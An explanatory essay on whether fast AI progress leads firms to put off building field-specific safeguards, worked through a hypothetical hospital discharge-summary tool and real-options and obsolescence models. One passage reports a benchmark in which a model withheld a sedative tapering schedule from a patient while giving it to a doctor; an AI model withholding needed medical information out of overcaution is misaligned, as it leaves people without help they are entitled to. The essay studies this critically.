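# Does Expected AI Progress Deter Investment in Domain-Specific Safeguards?

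## What are domain-specific safeguards, and why might firms put off building them?

A domain-specific safeguard is a test, control, monitoring system or procedure built to prevent harm from AI in one field. Examples include a drug-dose check in a hospital's software and a rule that sends certain AI-drafted contracts to a human lawyer. The underlying AI is usually general-purpose. A few large companies train models that can summarise, answer questions and write code, and developers frequently adapt them to particular fields, as the *International AI Safety Report* notes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A model provider is a company that builds such a model and sells access to it. A specialist firm adapts a provider's model for one field and sells or uses the result.

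A safeguard can take a specialist firm months to build, and general-purpose models improve so quickly that next year's model may do the same job unaided. A firm that expects this has a reason to wait, and the people its product affects may go without protection in the meantime. Whether firms actually wait, and whether anyone is worse off when they do, are separate questions.

### A tool that drafts discharge summaries

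Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that drafts discharge summaries. A discharge summary documents a patient's stay, including test results, diagnoses, treatment and follow-up, and the patient's family doctor relies on it afterwards. Clinicians usually write it by searching the electronic record, about 80% of which is free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*. The work is slow and dull, so there is a market for automating it. But if the draft omits a blood thinner or lists an outdated dose, the mistake can affect the patient's care after they leave the hospital.

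The company has a working tool but has not yet built four safeguards for it. A medication checker would compare every drug, dose and allergy in the draft with the hospital's prescribing records and flag any mismatch. A clinician-validated test set would hold past cases for which doctors have agreed what a correct summary contains, so the company could test each new version of the tool on them. Escalation rules would define when the tool must stop and pass a case to a person, for instance when two notes give conflicting information about an allergy. Incident monitoring would collect the errors staff find after launch and trace each one to a cause.

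Studies of real tools suggest that these safeguards are worth wanting. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to rate 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch academic hospital without telling them which summary in each pair was by a doctor and which was by an AI tool. Total scores did not differ, and the raters reported no invented facts. Yet both reviewers of a pair trusted the doctor's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI version in 85.3%. Twenty of the AI summaries scored two or less out of five for completeness, and five of those lacked medication details.

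*Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* (Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with doctors' own reports at a hospital in Granollers, Spain. Family doctors rated the AI drafts higher overall, by 8.14 to 7.30 out of ten, but they rated the hospital doctors' reports higher on allergies, because the AI tended to use stock phrases that left it unclear whether anyone had checked. The raters knew which report was which, and some of the authors work for INNEX, the technology company that helped to develop the tool, so the overall score deserves some caution. The allergy result is easier to believe because it goes against the authors' interest. Their remedy is to require that allergy information come from verified fields in the record or carry a flag until a physician confirms it, which is a good part of what a medication checker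 does.

A tool can have a high average score and still have these problems. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians mostly liked the AI summaries they used, but one summary had changed a patient's "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe". The physicians reported missing or confusing information more often than made-up information. Omissions are also harder to catch by reading the draft, because a reader sees nothing to question when a drug is missing.

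### Who controls what

The Dutch tool has a typical supply chain. OpenAI built the model, GPT-4o, and Microsoft's cloud service delivered it. Epic Systems, which makes the hospital's record software, chose the model, wrote its instructions and kept their exact text secret. The hospital could not change the model or the instructions. In the version now in routine use, clinicians must review and edit each draft before it becomes part of the record, so the final check falls to the hospital's staff, who have the least control over how the tool works.

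Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) argue in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that providers are unlikely to have the capacity or the sector knowledge to adapt their models for each use themselves. The number of uses alone would be too large for them to handle. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. A specialist firm, however, may know little about how the provider trained the model, and so may miss weaknesses that it inherits or creates. Williams and colleagues call the result "distributed responsibility".

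This division of labour parallels one between two traditions of safety work, which McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call upstream and downstream. Upstream safety concerns the general model. Its practitioners test the model's capabilities, hire experts to attack it, retrain it and add filters, mostly without reference to any particular use. They worry about risks such as bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

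Downstream safety comes from older engineering fields such as aviation and medical devices. It starts from a hazard in a known setting, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate. Engineers work back from the hazard to the failures that could cause it, such as a sticking valve, and add controls until the risk is acceptable. The controls needed depend on the setting. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it applies to frail people, while the same robot in a factory may most need a reliable way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach. For the discharge tool, the hazard is a wrong dose reaching the family doctor. This might happen if a prescription changed on the last morning of the stay, after the note that the tool summarised was written. No test of the general model would reveal this, because the problem lies in how one hospital keeps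 its records.

The two traditions also differ in the failure rates they tolerate. McDermid and colleagues point out that downstream engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure per million operations, whereas model evaluations of the time showed attacks getting past safety training at rates in the tens of per cent. They also give a warning that applies to the medication checker. If the checker runs on the same model as the drafting tool, or on one with similar training data, both may miss the same error. A more capable general model does not remove this problem, because part of the checker's purpose is to provide an independent check.

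Caution built into a general-purpose model can even get in the way when the model is used in a specific domain. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) gave several models matched clinical problems, worded once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's consultation. In one case, the patient had ten days left of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly, and no doctor willing to prescribe more. Anthropic's Claude Opus included a tapering schedule in all five graded answers to the doctor but in none of the five to the patient. Across five models, harmful omissions scored 0.38 points higher on a four-point scale with the patient's wording, or 0.22 in a second, independent scoring. Gringras chose cases in which caution and medical need conflict, so these numbers don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The cause is also unclear, because models with more safety training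 did not show a clearly larger gap. Still, a provider that tested only for harmful statements would have missed these failures.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that field-specific work adds something. Its benchmark uses 100 real requests by physicians for specialist advice, with ten variants of each, to compare 20 recent general and medical models with four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates. Depending on the system, advice carried potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. However, the tests date from mid-2026, and newer general models have come out since. A manager at the discharge-summary company could take the result as proof that specialist work is worthwhile, or could expect the next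 general model to erase the clinical tools' advantage.

### The costs of building now

Much of what the company would spend on its safeguards is a *sunk cost*, meaning money it cannot recover if it abandons the project. It could not sell a half-finished checker that fits one hospital's prescribing records, or recover the fees it paid clinicians for the weeks they spent agreeing on test cases. The benefits arrive over several years, and firms *discount* future benefits, counting a pound next year as worth less than a pound today, because today's pound could earn a return elsewhere and next year is uncertain.

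A safeguard can also lose value through *obsolescence*, when something better appears. The medication checker may work as well in its third year as in its first, yet be worth very little by then if the drafting model has stopped making the errors it catches. A firm that expects this sees fewer years of benefit for the same cost, and it may also see some value in waiting for the next model before deciding whether to spend the money.

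So far this covers only the firm's own accounts, but the patient neither bought the tool nor agreed to its terms. If a wrong dose puts her back in hospital, the company may lose a customer or face a claim, but she bears most of the harm, and the hospital and her family bear some of the rest. Economists call this harm to third parties an external cost. Here, *underinvestment* means spending less on safeguards than would be best after counting harm to everyone, including people outside the contract.

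By that definition, a firm can skip a safeguard without underinvesting. If a better model really will make the checker redundant within weeks, the checker is worth little to patients too, and building it might take clinicians' time away from more useful work.

### Why the worry arises now

Firms have always had to guess when something better would come along, but now it comes faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They estimate that a 75% score on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 model in January 2025, and 0.04 cents with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

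The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. A specialist firm that buys an ability as soon as it becomes available therefore pays just before the steepest drop. If the medication checker needs the strongest model on the market, waiting one quarter might cut the cost of running it by two-thirds.

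Researchers disagree about how far this carries over to a firm's bills. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full study behind the 13-fold figure, measures the cost of a benchmark score, and benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for work. Earlier estimates varied widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one that found a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and about threefold on another. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a quality-adjusted index from the posted prices of more than 3,000 models and found a much slower decline of 0.73 log points a year, so prices roughly halved each year. Zhu also found that the price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models that reason at length use more text, and customers pay by the amount of text. The discharge-summary company buys completed tasks, so Zhu's per-task finding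 may be closer to its experience than Epoch AI's figure.

No price index measures whether a model will notice a wrong dose. The Epoch AI estimate matters mainly because it shapes expectations. A manager who has watched abilities go from expensive to almost free in 18 months will find it natural to expect the same of the next safeguard on the list. But that manager should also notice that cheaper models make safeguards cheaper. For example, having a second model read every draft may have been a luxury in early 2025 but need not be now.

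### Three ways to respond

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. The company faces a similar commercial dilemma on a smaller scale, but it has options besides building everything or nothing.

A firm could postpone the product together with its safeguards. Doctors would keep writing summaries by hand, which takes time away from patients, and the summaries would often be late or incomplete. But the delay wouldn't expose anyone to a new product without safeguards.

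The company could launch the tool now without safeguards, hoping the next model will make them unnecessary. Patients would face the current model's hazards in the meantime. The company would probably argue that a clinician reads every draft, but Wu and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this is enough: the more accurate a system is, the more readily people accept its errors without noticing them.

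Or the company could build only the parts that will last. Agreed test cases remain largely useful when the model changes, because the company needs them to check whether the new model is better. Incident records and escalation rules that follow the hospital's own lines of responsibility also remain largely useful. Corrections for one model's particular mistakes may be useless after an upgrade, and the company could reasonably leave them out if something else covers those mistakes while the current model is in use. If nothing does, the company has launched without a safeguard against them, even if it planned to have one.

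These choices can look identical in a company's accounts, since each appears as lower spending on safeguards this year, but only launching without protection exposes people to unguarded harm. A regulator who saw spending fall across the industry would need to check whether hospitals were already using the tools on wards, and which hazards there had no safeguards, before concluding that anything had gone wrong.

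## When does it pay to wait for a better technology?

Firms had to choose between buying now and waiting for something better long before AI, and economists have worked out in some detail when waiting makes sense. The reasoning is easiest to follow in a case where there is no new technology and only the price is uncertain.

### Why a firm may postpone a profitable investment

Business schools teach that a firm should invest in a project if its *net present value* is above zero, meaning that its expected earnings, discounted to today's money, exceed its cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, uses an imaginary widget factory to show how this rule can go wrong. The firm pays $800 for the factory, which it can't recover, and the factory then makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150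 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The firm discounts at 10% a year.

If the firm builds now, it pays $800 for a factory with expected earnings worth $1,100, which leaves a net present value of $300. The usual rule is to build if that value is positive. But the firm does better if it waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up. Half the time it then pays $800 for a factory worth $1,650, and half the time it does nothing, so the plan is worth $386 in today's money. The firm loses a year of sales by waiting, but it avoids paying $800 for a factory worth $550.

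The right to build later is called a *real option*, after financial options, which give their holder the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a set price. A firm that builds uses up its option, so in Pindyck's example the full cost of building now is $800 plus the $386 option, which is more than $1,100. This argument holds only if the cost is sunk and the firm is free to wait. If the firm had to build now or never, it should build and take the $300. If building cost less than $642, the lost year of sales would outweigh the protection from waiting, and the firm should build at once.

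Most projects don't settle at a fixed value after one year. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solved the problem for a project whose value, V, keeps drifting up and down at random, and which the firm can buy at any time for a sunk cost, I. The firm does best to wait until V reaches a threshold:

V* = I × β / (β − 1)

Here β is a number above one. In Pindyck's version it depends on the interest rate r, the volatility σ (the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in V), and the cost of delay c, which is the yearly income the firm gives up by not owning the project, as a share of V:

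β = ½ − (r − c)/σ² + √( [(r − c)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ² )

With an interest rate of 4%, a cost of delay of 4% and a volatility of 20%, the terms in r − c vanish, β = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2, and V* is 2I. The firm should therefore wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If volatility is 30% instead, the threshold rises to about 2.8 times the project's cost. If volatility stays at 20% and the cost of delay doubles to 8%, the threshold falls to about 1.4 times the project's cost.

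The factor of two still appears in the published article, McDonald and Siegel (1986), which assumes that investors dislike risk but hold well-diversified portfolios. Later authors usually cite Dixit and Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) for the standard theory.

McDonald and Siegel also considered a project whose value can suddenly fall to zero, for instance because another firm brings out a cheaper or more sophisticated product. In their model, this risk has the same effect as a higher interest rate, which lowers the threshold for investing. With an interest rate of 2%, a variance (σ²) of 2% and no upward or downward trend, the firm again waits until the project is worth twice its cost. If there is also roughly a one-in-ten chance each year that the value vanishes, the threshold falls to one and a third times the cost. A firm that waits a year learns only that the drop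 hasn't happened yet, and it faces the same risk the next year.

The threat of obsolescence reduces what the project is worth, possibly to the point where the firm should never build it. A firm that expects the next model to make its medication checker pointless may therefore be right not to build it. The value of waiting doesn't explain that decision well, because the firm has concluded that the checker won't earn back its cost in time.

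### When the improvement goes only to those who wait

In Pindyck's example, a widget factory built today will sell its widgets at next year's price, just as one built later would. A higher chance of a price rise therefore makes building now more attractive, and above 88% it is better than waiting. New technology is different because an early buyer may be stuck with the old version.

Nathan Rosenberg argued in *On technological expectations* (1983), first published in 1976, that economists studying why firms were slow to adopt new machines had neglected firms' expectations about future technology. Waiting can be sensible for a manager who expects a technology to improve, even if it looks irrational to someone who assumes the technology will stay the same. David, in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, concluded that a government policy that speeds up innovation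 in machinery can slow its adoption, because buyers come to expect larger losses from obsolescence. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, later found support for Rosenberg's argument in data on firms' decisions.

Firms may also wait for a lower price. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of the field, includes models by Stoneman and Ireland in which firms delay because they expect the supplier's costs to fall.

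Balcer and Lippman (1984) turned Rosenberg's argument into a formal model in *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology*. In the model, a firm knows exactly what today's best technology is worth to it, but doesn't know when a better version will arrive. They showed that news of a discovery can lead the firm to put off buying technology already on sale, and that the firm waits longer when innovations are larger or more frequent.

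In *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption*, Farzin, Huisman and Kort (1998) added uncertainty about the size of each improvement as well as its date. In their model, technologies never get worse and the firm can't undo its choice. The firm adopts when the efficiency of the best available technology passes a threshold. If it can adopt only once, that threshold is higher than the net-present-value rule would require, so it waits longer. Doraszelski showed that the threshold is also higher for a firm that can switch a limited number of times, correcting an error that had led Farzin and colleagues to find no difference in that case.

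Doraszelski also distinguished the arrival of a new technology from the refinements that follow it, and showed that a firm may delay adoption until the early problems are fixed. The basic oxygen furnace, a breakthrough in steelmaking, dates from 1949, but no major American producer adopted it until 1964. By 1980 it accounted for about 80% of the country's steel capacity. Doraszelski suggested that waiting for refinements might explain lags like this, though steelmakers may also have been reluctant to scrap old furnaces that still worked.

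A firm that expects a better technology should still sometimes buy the current one. Grenadier and Weiss (1997), in *Investment in technological innovations*, model a firm that learns from what it buys, so adopting today's innovation makes it better at using tomorrow's. The model yields four possible strategies: buy every innovation, skip one and buy a later one, buy early and stick with that purchase, or wait for the new version and then buy the old one at a discount. Which is best depends on how soon the next innovation is likely to arrive, how good it will be, and how much the firm learns from the current one.

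*Technology Adoption under Uncertain Innovation Progress* (Roche, 2007) concludes that a firm should upgrade when its own technology has fallen well behind the best on sale and research is not close to producing something better still. In this model it is never best to buy the leading technology on the day it comes out, because research has just reached a new peak and may soon pass it.

### Deploying, piloting or waiting

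In most of these models, the firm either commits or waits. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) adds a third option, running a pilot, and applies the theory directly to AI. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI and business software, and discloses possibly holding investments whose value the paper's themes could affect.

The model has two dates. At the first, the firm knows how good AI is now, m₀, and has some skill at using it, k₀. At the second, it finds out the new level of AI, M, which has an average value of μ. Using AI for one period earns A × skill × level of AI, where A measures how valuable the task is. Full deployment has a sunk cost of I, and δ discounts the second period. The three choices are worth:

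- Deploy: A k₀ m₀ − I + δA(k₀ + d)[m₀ + ρ(μ − m₀)]
- Pilot: −p + δE[max(A(k₀ + ℓ)M − I, 0)]
- Wait: δE[max(A k₀ M − I, 0)]

A firm that deploys starts earning at once and gains skill d from running the system. But its system captures only a share, ρ, of the improvement in AI between the two dates. Tewari calls this share modularity or upgrade capture. It is near one if the firm can swap in a new model with little extra work, and near zero if it would have to rebuild. A firm that runs a pilot pays p and earns nothing in the first period, but learns ℓ. It can then deploy at the second date or walk away, which is why the formula has a "max" (E is the average over possible outcomes). A firm that waits has the same choice at the second date but learns nothing in the first period.

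Now suppose everyone raises their forecast of future AI by the same amount. All three choices become more valuable, but by different amounts. Waiting gains on deployment when

k₀ × (probability that a firm that waited will deploy later) > ρ(k₀ + d)

and piloting gains on deployment when

(k₀ + ℓ) × (probability that a firm that ran a pilot will deploy later) > ρ(k₀ + d).

The left side of each condition reflects how much a firm that waited can expect to benefit from better AI, and the right side reflects how much an existing system would benefit. If ρ is small, faster progress makes AI more attractive but makes deploying it today relatively less attractive, which Tewari calls the "AI waiting paradox".

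Tewari works through some cases with A = 1, k₀ = 0.8, I = 2, δ = 0.95, m₀ = 1, d = 0.2, ℓ = 0.4 and p = 0.12. Tewari chose these numbers to illustrate how the model behaves, not to estimate any real firm's costs or returns.

| Expected future AI (μ) | Upgrade capture (ρ) | Deploy | Pilot | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 | Deploy |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Pilot |
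| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Deploy |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Pilot |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Deploy |

If expected future AI is 1.8 and upgrade capture is 0.2, a firm that deploys earns 0.8 in the first period and pays 2, for a net loss of 1.2. In the second period, its skill is 1.0 and its system performs at 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.16, which is worth 1.102 after discounting. Deployment therefore loses 0.098 overall. Waiting is worth 0.014 and a pilot 0.117, so the pilot is best. If upgrade capture is 0.8 instead, deployment is worth 0.358, much more than waiting or a pilot.

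The pilot beats waiting by so much because it lowers the level of AI the firm needs to deploy later. Without a pilot, a firm with a skill of 0.8 will deploy at the second date only if AI has reached 2.5, and under Tewari's assumptions the chance of that is about 5%. After a pilot, a level of 1.67 is enough, and the chance is about 57%.

Deployment is the best choice once upgrade capture reaches a threshold:

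ρ* = (value of the best alternative − value of deploying with ρ = 0) / [δA(k₀ + d)(μ − m₀)]

When expected future AI is 1.8, the threshold is (0.117 + 0.25) / 0.76, or about 0.48. As the forecast improves, the threshold falls and then rises, from about 0.66 when expected future AI is 1.4 to 0.48 at 1.8 and 0.73 at 2.4. Moderate progress helps a flexible system because it has more improvement to absorb, but with very fast progress the pilot's value grows faster than the flexible system's.

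The two rows with low upgrade capture show the paradox. As expected future AI rises from 1.8 to 2.4, deployment goes from a small loss to a small profit, so a manager following the net-present-value rule would now deploy. But the pilot's lead also grows, from 0.215 to 0.710.

The case for piloting depends heavily on Tewari's assumption that a firm learns twice as much from a pilot as from full deployment, for 6% of the cost. Tewari also says, however, that the firm may learn more from full deployment because it meets real working conditions. If the firm learned only as much from the pilot as from deployment, the pilot's value in the 1.8 case would drop below zero, and a firm with low upgrade capture would do best to wait. Tewari also assumes that upgrade capture is free, while noting that a flexible design can make a system slower, more expensive and more complicated.

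The discharge-summary company from the previous section could pilot its medication checker on past cases that doctors have already reviewed. It would learn where the hospital keeps its prescribing data and which mismatches matter, and most of that would still be useful with a newer model. But the pilot would not protect current patients. If the hospital already uses the drafting tool, the company's "pilot early, commit late" plan leaves patients without a working checker until the company commits, and the company would bear little of any resulting harm.

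In Tewari's formulas, better AI always makes the firm's project more valuable. That fits a checker that runs on a general-purpose model and catches more errors as the model improves, but not one that becomes unnecessary because the drafting model has stopped making errors. A flexible design doesn't help in that case, and the company's project is again like the one in McDonald and Siegel's model, whose value can vanish.

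### Fast progress and uncertain progress

People often cite fast progress and uncertainty together to explain why firms are holding back on AI, but uncertainty can make waiting more attractive even when expected conditions don't improve. In the widget example, suppose next year's price will be $200 or $0 instead of $150 or $50. The average is still $100, so building now is still worth $300. Waiting is now worth $636, up from $386, because the firm gains from the higher good price and is no worse off from the lower bad one.

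Tewari proves the same for AI. If the range of possible outcomes widens around an unchanged average, waiting and piloting become more valuable, or at least no less valuable, while the value of deploying does not change. This holds regardless of upgrade capture, which matters when expected progress speeds up because it determines how much the firm will miss by committing early. A firm with a fully flexible design could therefore see no reason to delay over fast progress and still want to wait out a period of great uncertainty. Roche varied the average speed and the volatility of progress separately and found that an increase in either leads a firm to upgrade later.

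Uncertainty about *when* the next technology will arrive has a less predictable effect on investment. Most models assume that the chance of arrival is constant, however long it has been since the last one. In *Optimal technology adoption when the arrival rate of new technologies changes* (2015), that chance can change if nothing new has appeared for a while. More variation in the time between arrivals can then slow investment if the chance falls, or speed it up if the chance rises. So whether uncertainty is a reason to wait depends on what is uncertain and whether waiting would reveal it.

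### What makes waiting expensive

The simplest reason to invest without waiting is that the investment would pay off now. Only a firm that deploys receives the first period's earnings, and in Tewari's 1.8 case an extra 0.22 of those earnings would make deployment the best choice even with upgrade capture of 0.2. But much of the benefit of safeguards is the harm they prevent, which may bring the firm little income.

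Competition can also reduce the value of waiting. In a model by Reinganum that Hoppe describes, two firms can adopt a technology whose cost is falling, and the first to adopt takes business from the other. If both must fix their adoption dates in advance, one adopts early and the other late, and the early one earns more. Fudenberg and Tirole removed the advance commitment, so each firm tries to adopt just before the other, and the first adoption moves earlier until adopting first is no better than adopting second. Tewari handles competition more crudely, by subtracting a cost from the value of piloting and waiting. If delay costs the firm 0.1 in lost customers, the upgrade capture it needs in the 1.8 case falls from 0.48 to about 0.35.

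The prospect of a better technology still matters when there are rivals. Azevedo and Paxson (2007) describe a model by Huisman in which two competing firms' timing depends largely on how likely a second technology is to appear within a given period. Competition can also encourage delay. Hoppe also covers a model by Mariotti in which the first adopter reveals to everyone else whether the technology works, so each firm would prefer another to go first. A specialist firm might reasonably hope to copy a competitor's escalation rules after the competitor has made the mistakes. When firms do race to launch, they focus on what wins customers. If hospitals choose a discharge tool by how much time it saves, the fear of losing the contract will speed up the launch but may not improve the checker.

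Learning by doing, like current earnings, is a reason to invest sooner, because a firm gives it up by waiting. Ye, Paulson and Khanna (2018) model this in *Clean Energy Investment and Government Policies under Technology Risk*. A firm that hasn't yet invested can still choose any new technology. Once it invests, it is locked into one technology, but its costs fall as it gains experience. The firm benefits from smaller refinements to that technology both before and after it invests.

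Ye and colleagues find that the firm waits longer when new technologies are more frequent or more valuable, as in the earlier models. Faster learning brings investment forward, and if learning is fast enough and the next breakthrough is far enough away, the firm invests earlier than a firm that ignored technological change would. Small or rare refinements encourage early investment because the firm will receive them anyway, while large and frequent ones make waiting worthwhile.

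They use the model to explain a contrast in American energy. Wind and solar made up more than 67% of new generating capacity in 2015 and attracted over $33 billion in investment. Their costs were falling with experience, and the next generation of solar technology was decades away. Producers of cellulosic ethanol, a fuel made from grasses, wood and crop waste, made less than 4 million gallons that year against an original target of 3 billion. Ethanol producers were also learning quickly from experience, but firms expected two new refining methods within three to five years that would cut operating costs by 35% to 65%. This interpretation compares two industries that differ in many other ways, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

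In this respect AI looks more like ethanol than solar, since a specialist firm can usually expect a new model within months. Whether waiting pays could depend on how much of the new model's improvement reaches a system the firm has already built. If the medication checker works with any model and reads prescriptions through a standard connection to the hospital's records, a new release is closer to one of Ye and colleagues' refinements than to a breakthrough the firm has missed.

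Experience with an old technology can also discourage a firm from switching. Hoppe cites work by Jovanovic and Lach in which learning lowers the cost of using the old technology. Tewari distinguishes knowledge that carries over to the next system from knowledge that is tied to the current one. A team that spends a year learning the quirks of one model's prompts mostly gains the second kind. Incident records remain useful after a change of model, and a company that waits can't collect that year's incidents later.

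## When does a short useful life lead to too little safety work?

The return on a medication checker is the harm it prevents, and it brings in no sales of its own. An economist can still value it like any asset whose income might stop without notice, and calculate how short its useful life has to be before it is no longer worth building, for the firm and for everyone else.

### The value of a safeguard with an uncertain life

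Suppose a safeguard averts harm worth B a year and has a sunk cost of I. Model providers occasionally release something that does the same job. The arrival rate, a, is the expected number of such releases per year, and the carry-over share, k, is the fraction of the safeguard's value that remains after each one. The discount rate is r.

Let V be the value of a finished safeguard. Over a very short time dt, it averts harm worth B dt. A release arrives in that time with probability a dt and reduces the value to kV. Otherwise the value is still V. So

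V = B dt + (1 − r dt) × [a dt × kV + (1 − a dt) × V]

After multiplying out and dropping the terms in dt², which are negligible, this becomes rV = B − a(1 − k)V. The yearly return on the safeguard's value equals the harm it averts minus the expected loss of value to new releases. Solving for V and subtracting the cost gives the net value of building:

B / (r + a(1 − k)) − I

Economists value an inventor's monopoly in the same way, for example in lecture notes from Helsinki GSE. They set k to zero because the next inventor takes the whole market. The formula has no separate term for the option to wait because a firm learns nothing useful by waiting, as in McDonald and Siegel's model of sudden obsolescence.

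### The hospital checker

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real product. The checker costs $2m and prevents $4m of harm a year. The firm would bear half of that harm through claims, refunds and lost customers. Patients, their families and the hospital would bear the rest. The discount rate is 10%, and the next suitable release makes the checker worthless, so k is zero.

The checker is worth 2/(0.1 + a) million dollars to the firm, which exceeds its cost if a is below 0.9. It is worth 4/(0.1 + a) million dollars to society as a whole, which exceeds the cost if a is below 1.9. The average useful life is 1/a years, so the checker has to last about 13 months on average to be worth its cost to the firm, but only a little over six months to be worth it to society.

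When the rate a is below 0.9, the firm builds the checker, and building it is efficient. Above 1.9, the checker would cost more than the harm it averts, so not building it is efficient, even if it looks like neglect to an outsider. Underinvestment occurs only between those two rates. At a = 1.2, for instance, building the checker would leave the firm $0.46m worse off and society $1.08m better off.

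More generally, if k is zero, a firm that bears a share s of the harm will build when the arrival rate a is below sB/I − r. This limit is (1 − s)B/I lower than society's, so the two are equal if the firm bears all the harm. If the checker cost $0.2m instead of $2m, the firm would build it unless suitable releases came more than 9.9 times a year. The problem mainly affects safeguards that are expensive compared with the harm they avert in a year. The problem would be wider if the firm could also choose how thorough to make the checker, because a firm that bears half the harm would then make it less thorough than is best for society at any arrival rate.

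### If the firm hasn't launched yet

The calculation so far assumes that hospitals are already using the drafting tool. A firm that hasn't launched it can also delay the launch. Suppose the tool earns $3m a year, that these earnings equal its whole value to society before subtracting any harm, and that without the checker it causes the $4m of harm the checker would prevent. Suppose also that the next release will make the tool safe at no cost, whatever the firm has done before, so only the period before that release matters.

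| Choice | Firm, a = 1.2 | Society, a = 1.2 | Firm, a = 0.2 | Society, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch without the checker | $0.77m | −$0.77m | $3.33m | −$3.33m |
| Launch with the checker | $0.31m | $0.31m | $8.00m | $8.00m |
| Wait for the next release | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

At a = 1.2, the firm does best by launching without the checker, which is the worst choice for society. At a = 0.2, the firm expects the checker to last five years, so it builds the checker even though it still bears only half the harm.

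The option to delay the launch also changes what is efficient. Launching with the checker is good for society only if a is below 1.4. Between 1.4 and 1.9, the checker would be worth building for a tool already in use on the wards, but delaying the launch would be better still. Above 1.9, the checker isn't worth building, but launching without it still does $1m more harm than good each year. A firm that says the next model will fix the problem may be right not to build the checker, but that doesn't justify launching without it.

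### What a short life has to combine with

A short useful life leads to too little safety work only if something else also goes wrong. If the firm bore all $4m of harm and forecast progress correctly, it would build up to a rate of 1.9 and stop there, which is also the best level for society.

The obvious reason a firm might do too little safety work is that some of the harm falls on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A wrong dose in a discharge summary can cause harm like this. It may take weeks to make the patient ill, and by then another doctor is treating her and nobody connects her illness to the summary. Half may therefore be too high an estimate of the firm's share. If the share were a quarter, the firm would stop building at a rate of 0.4 instead of 0.9, though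 liability law can raise that share.

Customers could correct part of this if they could tell a safe product from an unsafe one. Suppose the hospital bears $1m of the $2m of harm that the firm escapes, through extra bed-days and staff time. A hospital that knew the checker worked would pay up to $1m a year more for a tool that had it. The checker would then be worth $3m a year to the firm, which would build it whenever the rate was below 1.4. But a hospital that can't verify that the checker works has no reason to pay more, since a rival firm with a worse checker, or none, can make the same claim. Omissions are also easy to miss, so the hospital could use the tool for a long time without finding out whether the checker works.

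Competition can lower or raise spending on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring advanced AI, argues that this spending should fall as competition increases if the cost is mostly fixed and upfront, because each firm sells less and so gains less from being safe. If two firms each served half the hospitals, each would still pay $2m for a checker but would save only $1m a year, and would stop building at 0.4. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result with a model in which competing firms bear the cost of accidents themselves and can buy safety in small amounts, as extra training data. Competition generally leads those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. That result depends on firms bearing the costs, so it is less reassuring about harm to patients who can't make a claim.

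### Wrong forecasts

Now suppose the firm expects a = 1.2 but the true rate is 0.4. It expects the checker to last ten months on average, so it doesn't build it. The checker would have lasted two and a half years on average, and building it would have been worth a net $2m to the firm and $6m to society.

The firm has hurt itself here, and it would have built the checker if its forecast had been accurate. It would also have built the checker with the wrong forecast if it had been responsible for all $4m of the harm, because it would then build at any expected rate below 1.9. When a firm has less at stake, a smaller forecasting error is enough to stop it from building.

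The firm could change its mind later, but it would probably learn slowly. The chance of a year without a suitable release is 30% if the rate is 1.2 a year and 67% if it is 0.4, so one such year is only modest evidence against the forecast. If the firm notices the error after a year and builds the checker then, the delay costs it about $0.8m on average and costs society about $2.4m.

Underestimating AI progress can benefit society because it partly offsets a firm's tendency to ignore harm to others. A firm that expects a rate of 0.4 when the true rate is 1.2 builds the checker and loses $0.46m, but society gains $1.08m. Building the checker is a loss for both the firm and society only if the true rate is above 1.9.

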